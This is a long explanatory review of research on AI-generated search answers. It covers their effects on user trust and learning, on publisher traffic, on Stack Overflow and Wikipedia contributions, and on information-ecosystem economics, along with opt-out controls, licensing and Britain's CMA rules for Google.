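People moved the pointer over a source about 27 times when the cards were below the answer and 24 times when they were in the sidebar, compared with four or five times for the two hidden displays. Some of this hovering was probably accidental, since the pointer can pass over visible cards as the user scrolls. Clicks were rare with every display, ranging from an average of 0.32 per person with the pop-up card to 0.85 with the list behind a button, and most people opened no source. The pop-up card may have had the fewest clicks because its extract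 satisfied people's curiosity.

Visible sources did not clearly help people learn. When answers had few citations, people who saw sources as cards below the answer or in the sidebar reported learning less than people who saw no sources. The estimates imply that this difference disappears at around 25 citations. But these results rely on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and the statistical model adjusted for hovering and clicking, which the displays had changed. The evidence that the display affected ratings such as credibility and satisfaction is even weaker, because four of the 48 estimates were statistically significant and two or three would be expected by chance alone.

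### Trust in links that nobody opens

A link can affect readers who never click it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults the results of searches on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccinations. For each search, everyone saw the same information, taken from Google's AI Overviews. The researchers varied whether it appeared as a generated answer or as ordinary search results, and whether the generated answer had references.

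People trusted the answer more and were more willing to share it with a friend when it had references. Invented or broken references had the same effect as valid ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology. It also varied by subject and was statistically clear for only three of the nine searches.

Readers in the experiment treated references as a sign of quality without establishing whether they were real. Those who trusted the text despite a broken link were not necessarily misinformed, because the text was the same whether or not the links worked. But trusting references this way is a risk when an answer goes beyond its sources, as Xu and colleagues found for about 11 per cent of the claims in AI Overviews. References did have some of their intended effect, since people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the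 results.

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting to show how sure the model was of different passages. The highlighting reduced trust in the answer, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. Highlighting may therefore help people notice errors, as it did in the vehicle experiment, but also make them doubt correct statements.

Google has changed the model behind AI Overviews since this experiment. The change probably affects these results less than the results on speed and errors, because Li and Aral kept the text constant and varied only what surrounded it.

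### Writing advice after a summary

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on learning, with seven experiments and 10,462 participants in total. Melumad and Yun theorise that finding and combining sources helps people understand a subject, so a reader who receives a finished summary gains shallower knowledge.

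*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to research how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a hypothetical friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time on their research and said they had learned fewer new things. Their advice was also shorter and varied less from person to person.

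People who read a summary in the style of ChatGPT showed signs of shallower learning than people given the same information as a set of linked websites. Melumad and Yun ran this experiment with another 1,979 people, each allowed a single query, to rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had simply given people fewer facts than the websites did. The difference also appeared when they compared Google's AI Overviews with ordinary Google results, and when they used a version of ChatGPT that supplied links. About 800 people took part in the experiment with links, and only about one in four opened any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

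The researchers asked 1,501 other people to rate the advice without telling them how its writers had researched it. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these raters found advice based on a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) criticises the study for measuring learning through people's own ratings and for not controlling what information they found or already knew. The first criticism is fair. The quality of the advice people wrote is also an indirect measure of learning, since someone can know a lot about tomatoes and still write only three lines for a fixed payment. The second criticism is weaker, because random assignment should have spread prior knowledge evenly between the groups and one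 of the experiments gave everyone the same facts.

### Tests of knowledge

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) compared what people learned with ChatGPT and with Google. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with one of the two. The Google group added "-ai" to every query to remove the AI Overview. At the end, everyone took a knowledge test of nine multiple-choice questions and four open ones, which included comparing two meal plans and writing a three-day plan.

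The ChatGPT group did worse on average, especially on questions that required judgement. Participants' diaries suggest this was because ChatGPT tended to produce something ready to use, such as a meal plan, without the principles behind it, so a user may never learn why one plan is healthier than another. People in this group also felt less in control of what they found and had to put more thought into managing the search.

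Yu and Karatoprak Ersen asked participants to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as making students wear school uniforms, before and after using a search engine or a chatbot. Participants also explained their own position. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored the explanations for coherence and for the perspectives they included. They had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both measures, but neither difference was statistically significant.

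This result is reassuring, but it can't rule out a moderate loss. With two groups of about 97 people, an experiment will often miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Many people already know the usual arguments about school uniforms, so they have little to learn from either tool. The researchers also changed how they counted new arguments after seeing the responses, because most people had not repeated their earlier ones.

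The two studies also tested different kinds of learning. Chatbots are good at listing arguments about uniforms, but judging an unfamiliar meal plan requires an understanding of nutrition that a list of dinners doesn't provide. The loss therefore seems more likely when people need to apply what they have read, although one experiment on nutrition is not enough to establish this.

Few of these studies test what people remember later. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compared a chatbot, the web and books, and repeated its test after two weeks. The book group scored lowest immediately after studying, but its average gap with the chatbot group had narrowed by the second test. Testing people immediately after they study may therefore overstate how well quick methods work.

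### Narrower questions

The way people ask questions can limit the views they encounter. Someone who favours school uniforms might type "school uniforms" into a search engine and see headlines from both sides. In a chat, she might ask "How do uniforms improve discipline?" and get a good answer to only that question. Aral and colleagues describe experiments in which people using a conversational system asked for and read a narrower set of views than people using ordinary search results. A system that expressed opinions tended to reinforce what its users already believed. In the diaries kept by Mittal and colleagues' participants, the chat format and ChatGPT's personalised replies also seemed to narrow people's queries.

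There is also evidence against this. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's experiment, people who used the chatbot listed about as many new arguments as people who used the search engine, although they each had to give arguments for both sides, which may have prompted them to look for both. Gholami and colleagues found that new users of assistants browsed more widely, but this is weaker evidence because someone can visit more sites and still see only one side of a particular debate.

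AI Overviews contain less varied text than ordinary search results, so even a neutral question may return fewer views unless the answer sets out both sides.

### Summaries that change opinions

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people simulated search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, from people who saw no summary.

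| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 is modest: about 60 per cent of those who read the summary of benefits would have a more favourable attitude than the average person who saw no summary, compared with 50 per cent if the summary had no effect. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but their position had no clear effect on intentions or support for policies. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue and on those who trusted AI.

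Every summary in the experiment took one side. Grossman and colleagues found that real AI Overviews sometimes open by taking a side too. A balanced summary might change opinions less, or move people with strong views towards the middle. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded within days.

The experiment can't show that generated text is especially persuasive, because the comparison page had no paragraph in the same position arguing for one side. A passage copied from a website might have been just as persuasive. The concern is more about reach, because one company's summary can appear above the results for everyone who asks the same question.

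### Readers who could not use the pages

Most of these experiments compare a generated answer with pages that the participants could read fairly easily. The participants were mostly Americans or native English speakers, and many of the topics were familiar. The experiments therefore leave out some of the people who may gain the most from generated answers.

Suppose a woman in Chicago who reads mainly Polish gets a hospital letter in English. She can ask a chat assistant to explain the letter in Polish, then ask for a simpler explanation of one term. A search engine might give her ten accurate English pages that she can't use, so without the assistant she may get no answer. The vehicle experiment did not measure part of this benefit because its tool could not take follow-up questions.

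Education research offers some evidence that explanations adapted to the learner help. *The calculator analogy* describes four reviews from 2025 that combined many studies and found generally positive effects of language models on students' achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials of adaptive learning aids, with 955 students in total. Students who used the aids scored about half a standard deviation higher on theory tests. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very uncertain.

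Unlike an answer above a list of links, a learning aid designed for a course may ask the student questions or hold back the solution. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* reports that undergraduates who used ChatGPT felt more mentally engaged but did worse on tests than a group that used traditional study methods.

The people who benefit most may also find it hardest to notice a mistake. The Polish reader could follow a link to an English medical page and still be unable to check the answer against it. Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among less educated people, which adds to this concern.

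### Generated text or less reading

People who use generated answers could learn less because the finished text leaves them too little to work out for themselves, or because they spend less time reading. If time is the cause, someone who read the answer for longer or opened a few of its sources would lose little. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes roughly this view. He told Science News Explores that the tool's value depends on how people use it, and that following the links or checking facts would bring some of the benefits of an ordinary search.

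The existing experiments don't separate these explanations. Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, so missing information can't be the cause, but people could still stop reading the summary sooner. Mittal and colleagues had everyone spend at least ten minutes a day and still found worse results with ChatGPT, so time is probably not the whole explanation. But their two groups read different material, since ChatGPT tended to supply plans more than principles. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's experiment, the chatbot's users spent longer and learned about as much as the others, so either the format made no difference or the extra time made up for a loss.

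Adjusting the results for reading time afterwards would not solve the problem. People who are more interested in the topic read for longer and also learn more, so the adjustment would mix the effects of reading time and interest. Researchers would have to set the reading time themselves.

An experiment could give everyone the same facts about a subject such as growing vegetables. One group would read them on separate web pages, another in a generated answer, and a third in a summary by a human writer. Half of each group would stop whenever they liked, and the other half would study for exactly ten minutes. Everyone would take the same test immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. They would have to apply the facts, for example by correcting a bad planting plan.

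If people who read the generated answer did worse only when they could stop early, the cause would be that they read less. If they also did worse after ten minutes of reading, the cause would be the format itself. Comparing them with people who read the human summary would then show whether the problem was limited to text from a language model or applied to summaries of any kind. Another group could read web pages chosen by someone else, to test whether people learn from selecting sources as well as from reading them.

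A short answer can't fill ten minutes, so readers in such an experiment would have to reread it, ask follow-up questions or receive a much longer text. Each of these would make the generated answer less like the one people get from Google, which saves them time because it is short.

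## What lost visits do to the production of new material

A reader who doubts a generated answer can check it only if people keep writing pages on the subject. Answer engines depend on those pages too, especially for anything recent.

Critics fear a feedback loop. Visits pay for new material or give people a reason to write it, so if generated answers reduce visits, people may write less, and later answers will have less to draw on. Xu and colleagues add that answer engines short of good reporting might rely more on social media posts and become less accurate. The experiments on AI Overviews established that clicks fall, but not whether people then publish less, which depends on why they publish.

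### When an article stops paying

For a publisher that lives on advertising, an article is worth publishing if

visits × revenue per visit + licence income ≥ cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that an article costs $300 to produce and attracts 20,000 visits, each of which earns 2 cents. It brings in $400 and makes a profit of $100. Search engines supply 60 per cent of the visits, or 12,000. The publisher breaks even at 15,000 visits, so if the other visits stay the same, it can lose 5,000 search visits, or about 42 per cent of them.

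If the 38 per cent fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured applied to every search that led to this article, its profit would shrink to about $9. With the 60 per cent fall in search visits that Chartbeat recorded for small publishers, the article would lose $44.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes how publishers that once relied on income from clicks are now looking for ways to charge for the content itself. Income from licensing their content to an AI company would let them lose more visitors and still produce new articles.

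| Licence income from the article | Fall in search visits at which it stops paying |
|---|---|
| $0 | 42% |
| $50 | 63% |
| $100 | 83% |
| $140 | 100% |

This works only if the income depends on the article. A fixed annual fee for a newspaper's archive may keep the company in business, but it doesn't increase what the company earns from publishing another article.

Output does not fall in proportion to traffic, because articles differ in cost. With the same visits and no licence income, an article that cost $380 would lose money if search visits fell by more than about 8 per cent. One that cost $150 would still make a profit with no search visits, since the other 8,000 visits bring in $160. The articles most at risk are those that barely made a profit before, which could include an expensive investigation as well as a page that few people wanted.

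### Advertisements on the cited pages

Xu and colleagues collected 61,212 links from AI Overviews and found that at least 50.6 per cent led to pages with display advertising, which generally earns nothing unless someone loads the page. The true share is higher, because the researchers counted the social media and video pages they had not opened as having no advertisements. Without those pages, the figure is about 59 per cent.

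The share ranged from 27 per cent for travel to 63 per cent for hobbies. Lost visits can still hurt publishers in fields with a low share, because many health and travel sites earn money from subscriptions or sales, which also require a visit.

Google can still show advertisements on results pages that have an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues found at least one on 164 of the 7,583 pages with an overview, or 2.2 per cent, and on 39 of those pages an advertisement appeared above the overview. They conclude that Google keeps its advertising income while publishers lose theirs. The count only weakly supports this, because trending searches attract few advertisers and counting advertisements does not show what they earned. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is better evidence, because hiding the overviews made no detectable difference to clicks on advertisements. Google can also earn money from advertisements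 inside the overview. Xu and colleagues saw none there, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that Google had extended them to more devices and countries by late 2025.

None of this shows that a publisher wrote less. Xu and colleagues do mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that shut down after its traffic fell by 90 per cent, but one closure cannot show how often this happens or whether other sites took over the subject.

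### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The clearest evidence of lost material comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions without pay. Questions are contributions too, because they prompt answers that later visitors can read. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, neither the question nor the answer is posted there.

Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT. Weekly questions and answers fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the earlier decline, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available, and two were for mathematics,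 which ChatGPT did badly at the time. After six months, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. The paper treats this as a lower bound, since some users of the other sites probably turned to ChatGPT as well.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimate in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12 per cent. They also found fewer questions on the site, but no decline in Reddit communities on the same programming topics. They attribute the difference to the stronger social ties in Reddit's communities, which a chatbot can't easily replace.

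It is less clear who stopped contributing. Burtch and colleagues found that questions came increasingly from older accounts, so newcomers seem to have left first. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped users by how often they had posted before and found that beginners and experts had cut back by similar amounts. They also found no significant change in the votes that posts received, so by that measure the quality of the material did not fall.

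Stack Overflow also produced fewer solutions. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22 per cent fewer answers after ChatGPT's release than before it, and 26 per cent fewer questions whose asker had accepted an answer. These figures include any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed the site until November 2025. By then, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was roughly 80 per cent below the pre-ChatGPT trend. They did not compare the site with others, so some of that gap may have causes other than ChatGPT.

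They also had a language model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from a third of the total to about 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Programmers probably still posted fewer advanced questions than before, because the total fell so much. If it fell by 80 per cent, the average for all 30 languages, every 100 expected questions became 20, of which about 11 were advanced, compared with 15 before. Python lost more than most of the languages.

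The easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects that the site had already covered heavily. Many had probably been answered before, so later readers may lose little. People continued to bring new problems to the site. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface, for example, was about 19 times as large as before ChatGPT. The greater loss may be of new contributors, because beginners have traditionally started with easy problems, and some of them would have gone on to answer harder ones.

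### Readers and editors on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has no advertising income to lose, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts it, has warned that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

In October 2025 the foundation reported that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to generative AI and search summaries, as Pew Research Center noted in January 2026. Crawlers and other software viewed pages more than 88 billion times in 2025.

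The evidence that editing fell is much weaker. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of popular, recently created articles. They then compared articles that closely resembled the model's version with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Among articles up to six months old, the similar ones lost about 29,000 views and about seven edits a month relative to the others, but the estimate for edits was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The researchers found no clear effect on edits to articles more than about ten months old.

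Even the result for views calls for caution. The gap opened mainly because views of the dissimilar articles rose, while views of the similar ones changed little. The articles in this comparison also date from mid-2021 or later, and GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021. That text would have contained little about many of their subjects, so readers probably were not getting the same information from ChatGPT.

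*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six language editions from countries where ChatGPT was available with six from countries where it was not, and found no effect on the number of edits or editors. Both studies cover a period before AI Overviews became a standard part of Google, and editors may react more slowly than readers.

More recent figures from The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, show that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37 per cent. The Signpost doubts that AI is the main cause and suggests that younger people prefer scrolling through short fragments to searching and reading. ChatGPT appeared more than halfway through that period, which supports this doubt. Still, if a shrinking group does more of the work, the number of edits can stay steady for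 years while recruitment gets worse.

AI may also help people contribute. Research summarised in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) suggests that language models make it easier to start editing Wikipedia but raise the standard other editors expect.

### A model of information collapse

Economists have begun to work out when lost visits could cause the supply of information to collapse. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) builds on Joseph Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman's 1980 argument that no investor would pay to research a company if market prices already reflected everything there was to know about it. Similarly, a newspaper has little reason to investigate a story if an AI company passes on the findings and keeps the readers.

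In the simplest version of the model, all information is true and every producer publishes something different. Producers earn money only from the time people spend on their sites, so subscriptions play no part. A share λ of people's reading time goes to intermediaries such as chatbots and earns the producers nothing. More new information attracts more reading time, but less than proportionally, and each extra piece costs more to produce than the last. Producers then publish this amount:

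new information = [(1 − λ) × v / c]^(1 / (ε − σ))

Here v is the value of new information to readers and c is the cost of producing it. The exponent depends on how steeply costs rise with output (ε) and how strongly reading time responds to new information (σ). The total stock grows only when producers add information faster than it becomes obsolete.

The ratio v / c is highest when the stock of knowledge is neither very small nor very large. New research is difficult when people have little to build on, and one more fact is worth little when they already know a great deal.

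Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet choose numbers for their diagrams that make the exponent equal to 1. If λ then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, producers at first publish a quarter less (0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75). As the stock shrinks, new information becomes more valuable relative to its cost, and the stock settles about 19 per cent below its old level. But if λ passes about 0.5, information becomes obsolete faster than producers replace it, until none is left. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, so they give no reason to expect a real collapse at 0.5.

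AI can also make research cheaper and help people use what is already known. In the model, these improvements may raise the amount of information, but they may also lower it, because producers gain less from being first when news spreads faster. Only the loss of direct visits has a definite effect, which is harmful.

The model treats λ as given, although AI companies influence it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect that a monopolist would have a reason to leave producers enough visitors to continue, while competing companies might not. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models this for answer engines that keep part of each page's value instead of returning visits. In its numerical example, a single engine that plans for the long term keeps about 54 per cent. With five engines the figure is 69 per cent, and with fifty it is 72 per cent, close to the 74 per cent at which the supply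 of open pages dies out. An engine that keeps less gives up that value alone but shares the benefit with its rivals, like a fishing boat that leaves fish in the sea.

His result depends heavily on the assumption that income from search visits, not donations or subscriptions, pays for all new open pages. If that were true, Wikipedia could not survive without search traffic, which is hard to believe of a site written by volunteers.

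### Original work and pages written for search

Losing some pages would matter little. Many websites explain how long cooked rice keeps, but much of the advice comes from a few public agencies that don't depend on advertising. If half of those websites closed, an answer engine could still use the agencies' pages. The Stack Overflow results fit this more hopeful view, since easy questions on well-covered subjects declined most. But they come from a single site for programmers, and assuming the same of local news would be risky.

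Two economic models suggest that original work could suffer more than other work. *Market Design for AI* (2026) assumes that AI companies prefer material typical of what people produce. The market then weakens the incentives of innovative creators more than those of creators who follow trends, which the paper calls an "originality penalty". In Peyronnet's model, the best publishers are the first to shut out answer engines, because they can earn the most from subscriptions and licences. Their work would still exist, but fewer people could read it for free.

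Zhang and colleagues found that AI Overviews increased comments on Reddit, but found no clear effect on the number of new posts or of people writing them. Visitors may have added to existing discussions without starting more of them.

Cheaper production could keep some pages profitable. If AI reduced the cost of the $300 article to $200, the article would still cover its cost after losing up to 83 per cent of its search visits. But AI saves more on rewriting a press release than on attending a council meeting, so the savings may go mostly to pages that add little. Cheaper writing also lets more sites compete for the same readers, which would leave each with fewer visits.

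It makes false articles cheaper as well. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's fuller model, some readers can recognise falsehoods and others cannot. If half of them can, and σ is set as in the diagrams, producers publish no false articles as long as these cost at least half as much as true ones. If false articles cost only 40 per cent as much, they make up 56 per cent of new material. The model has no penalty for a damaged reputation, so it probably exaggerates how quickly established newspapers would start publishing false articles. This omission matters less for anonymous websites, which have little reputation to lose.

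Generated pages may affect later models too. Chaimanowong (2026) argues in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that cheap generated material could crowd out human work and contaminate training text. Moshe Vardi, in *Communications of the ACM*, cites a 2024 experiment in which models trained indiscriminately on generated text lost the rarer parts of what they had learned. He also gives the counterargument that developers can avoid this if they keep human writing in the training data and add generated text to it.

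## Opt-outs, payments, regulation and interface design

Publishers that lose visitors to generated answers can refuse to supply text for those answers, hoping to get their readers back, or they can sell a licence and accept money instead. Regulators have mostly tried to make both options easier. Designers have proposed changing the answers themselves, so that readers can reach the sources more easily or have more reason to look at them.

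### Refusing crawlers

The usual way to refuse a crawler is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the publisher's website. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should stay out of. These two lines tell GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, to keep off the whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it. A publisher that wants to enforce it has to block the crawler at the server. The file also cannot remove text that a developer has already collected, or copies of an article on other sites.

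Blocking a training crawler does not keep a site's content out of AI Overviews. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and for search, so a newspaper can block one and allow the other. Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, for its ordinary results and for the AI features in Search. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI is integral to how Search works, so the rules a site sets for Googlebot apply to both. A newspaper that blocked Googlebot to stay out of AI Overviews would also lose its ordinary listings.

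Zhao and Berman estimated how traffic changed at news publishers that blocked AI crawlers before Google launched AI Overviews. About three-quarters of the top publishers in their data did so, at various times from mid-2023. The researchers dated each block from archived robots.txt files and compared visits to that site with visits to publishers that had not yet blocked the crawlers or never did. Within six weeks of a block, weekly visits were about 7 per cent lower than expected from this comparison. Some of the lost visits could have come from the crawlers themselves, so the researchers repeated the analysis with Comscore's panel of human users. The fall was again about 7 per cent, but that estimate was imprecise. The estimates for smaller publishers were also negative and imprecise.

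Zhao and Berman think assistants may have mentioned the newspapers less, so that fewer people thought of visiting them. This does not easily explain such a fast fall, because a block affects only what a developer collects afterwards, and a model already trained on information about a newspaper does not lose it in six weeks. A publisher might also have tightened its paywall at about the time it blocked the crawlers, and the comparison could not separate the effects of the two changes. The result is therefore better evidence that blocking fails to bring readers back than that it drives them away. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

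Publishers also changed their pages. Zhao and Berman found that interactive elements on news pages grew by 68 per cent relative to retail sites, while the amount of text did not grow faster. They interpret this as a move towards material a language model can't easily reproduce. But advertising and tracking components also grew by 50 per cent, so some publishers may simply have been trying to earn more from each remaining visit.

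### Leaving AI Overviews

In June 2026 Google began testing a setting that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover but keeps it in ordinary results. The test started with some British site owners. By 31 August the setting was available to all websites, according to a Google notice quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). The table compares it with Google's older controls.

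| Control | What it withholds | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| noindex | The page, from all of Google Search | Nothing in Search |
| nosnippet | Extracts from the page in Search | The ordinary link, without an extract |
| Google-Extended | Text for training Gemini models and for answers in the Gemini app | Ordinary results and AI Overviews |
| Search generative AI setting | Text and links in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | Ordinary results and training |

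A publisher that wants to keep its content out of both AI answers and AI training has to use two of these controls. In *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, PPC Land explains that all sites are included by default and that a change normally takes effect within one or two days. It also argues that small operators are the least likely to use the setting because they have nobody to follow Google's announcements. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promises not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search, but warns that sites that opt out will get no traffic from its AI features.

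The setting does not remove the overview. If other sites can answer the question, Google will write one from their pages and place it above the publisher's ordinary link. Suppose a site about houseplants ranks first for 1,000 searches. At the click rates Agarwal and Sen measured for the top result, its ordinary link would get about 120 clicks below an overview and 230 without one. Suppose also, to invent a figure, that a link inside the overview would bring the site another ten clicks.

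| What happens | Clicks to the site |
|---|---|
| The site stays in the overview | 120 + 10 = 130 |
| The site leaves and Google uses other pages | 120 |
| All suitable sites leave and no overview appears | 230 |

A site that opts out alone loses, even though it would gain a great deal if every site opted out. Opting out should work better for a publisher with information nobody else has. If a local newspaper is the only outlet at a council meeting and withholds its report from Google, Google has nothing to summarise until another site rewrites the story.

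Ten clicks may be too few. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) describes removing his search marketing site from the AI features and concludes that citations matter more than he had thought. He tested only one site, and readers in its field probably use AI search heavily. Opting out may also remove news publishers from the row of news stories that Overviews sometimes contain. One analyst quoted in Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now* expects this, but Google has not confirmed it.

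Some publishers, including the Daily Mail and the review site Trusted Reviews, delayed testing Google’s AI opt-out because they first wanted to know how many clicks the AI features sent them (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google now supplies figures that show what a site would lose by opting out, but not how many clicks it would regain if its competitors opted out too.

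Successful opt-outs may harm readers. Gemini already doesn't use content from the BBC, Reuters and other publishers that opted out of it. If careful publishers leave and careless ones stay, the answers will get worse, even for people who would never have opened a newspaper's page. Publishers can reply that they have no duty to supply a competing product free of charge, and that worse answers would give Google a reason to offer them better terms.

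### Licences and charges for crawling

A licence restores the publisher's income, which can pay for new articles. It doesn't bring people back to the site, so it cannot give writers an audience or Wikipedia new editors.

Large companies have signed most of the known agreements. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the Journal and The Times in London, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's products. Reuters also reported that year that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its discussions. The people who wrote the discussions receive none of the money. In December 2025 Google began a pilot that pays a small group of news publishers, including Der Spiegel, El País and the Guardian, while it tests AI summaries of articles on their Google News pages. The pilot does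 not entitle other publishers to payment when an AI Overview uses their work.

Sites without a licensing department could charge crawlers automatically. Cloudflare began testing such a system, Pay Per Crawl, in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The crawler's operator must accept the price to receive the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the publisher. The system needs crawlers that identify themselves honestly and operators that are willing to pay, and publishers must be able to block all other crawlers.

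A charge per crawl also only weakly reflects how much people use the material. The hypothetical $300 article in the previous section fell $44 short after losing 60 per cent of its search visits. At one cent per crawl, crawlers would have to fetch it 4,400 times to make up the $44. Yet a company can fetch an article once, keep a copy and use it in a million answers. A payment for each answer that draws on the article would track its use more closely, but only the AI company can count those answers. It would also have to decide how much of each answer came from each page.

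Payment may favour large publishers and large AI companies. Negotiating with a million small websites would cost an AI company more than most of their pages are worth to it, while a new search company may be unable to afford the licences that Google and OpenAI can buy. Collective licensing could help small publishers, because one organisation would negotiate for all of them and share out the money. Fees that rise with a company's revenue would be easier for new AI companies to afford. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the money, and if the shares depended on citations, sites would have a new reason to write pages for machines.

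Some researchers want to make payment compulsory. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued that an opt-out would not work and called for mandatory licensing, according to a summary of their submission in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. They pointed to European copyright law, which let publishers refuse Google or demand a fee but left them too weak to insist on one.

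Compulsory payments can leave publishers worse off. In Spain, Google closed its news service instead of paying, and publishers lost visits. A threat to withdraw AI Overviews would worry publishers less, because the experiments suggest that they would gain clicks if Google did so, although users who find the overviews convenient would lose out.

### The British requirements

Britain has gone furthest in regulating the relationship between Google and publishers. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal category for companies with lasting market power, which allows the regulator to set rules for how they behave. It does not mean that Google broke the law. On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed the first of these rules. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must:

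- let publishers withhold their pages from both the training and the answers of its AI products, inside and outside Search
- avoid penalising publishers that do so, for example by ranking them lower
- explain how it uses their material, and give them detailed figures on how users engage with it in Search's AI features
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them

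The rule covers all publishers, not only news organisations. Most of it took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withdraw individual pages, which would allow a newspaper to keep its investigations out of the answers and leave its cinema listings in. The rule applies to answers shown to people in the United Kingdom and lasts until October 2030 unless the CMA changes it. Google must report on its compliance every six months for the first year.

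Google argued that controls for individual pages would force it to crawl sites constantly and would make results inconsistent. The CMA found no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offered similar controls for other purposes. Google also objected to giving publishers separate choices about training and answers in its products outside Search, saying they could "free-ride" by accepting the traffic from answers while refusing the training that makes the answers possible. The CMA left Google's existing combined control in place for those products.

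Several publishers had asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. DMG Media argued that a publisher might feel obliged to stay in AI Overviews because of their prominence and would then have to accept AI Mode too. The CMA rejected the idea because it considered the extra controls too complicated and saw no evidence that they were necessary. It also allowed Google to keep using open-source datasets, even if they contain pages that a publisher has withdrawn. The PPA, which represents British magazine publishers, welcomed the rule but complained that the CMA had not adopted some of its key recommendations.

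The News Media Alliance, an American trade association, preferred that Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. Publishers could then disallow the AI crawler in robots.txt and check their server logs for any visits from it. The CMA rejected this as more expensive. It cited an estimate that Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so a second crawler on that scale would burden millions of sites as well as Google. DMG Media and the Guardian replied that the extra load on their servers would be small.

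The rule does not require payment. The CMA expects publishers to negotiate from a stronger position because they can refuse, and says it will introduce further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value" if needed. The houseplant example suggests why the right to refuse may not be enough. A publisher that would lose clicks by opting out on its own gains little bargaining power from threatening to do so. The CMA acknowledged publishers' concern that they could not afford to opt out and promised to monitor whether they obtain fair payment.

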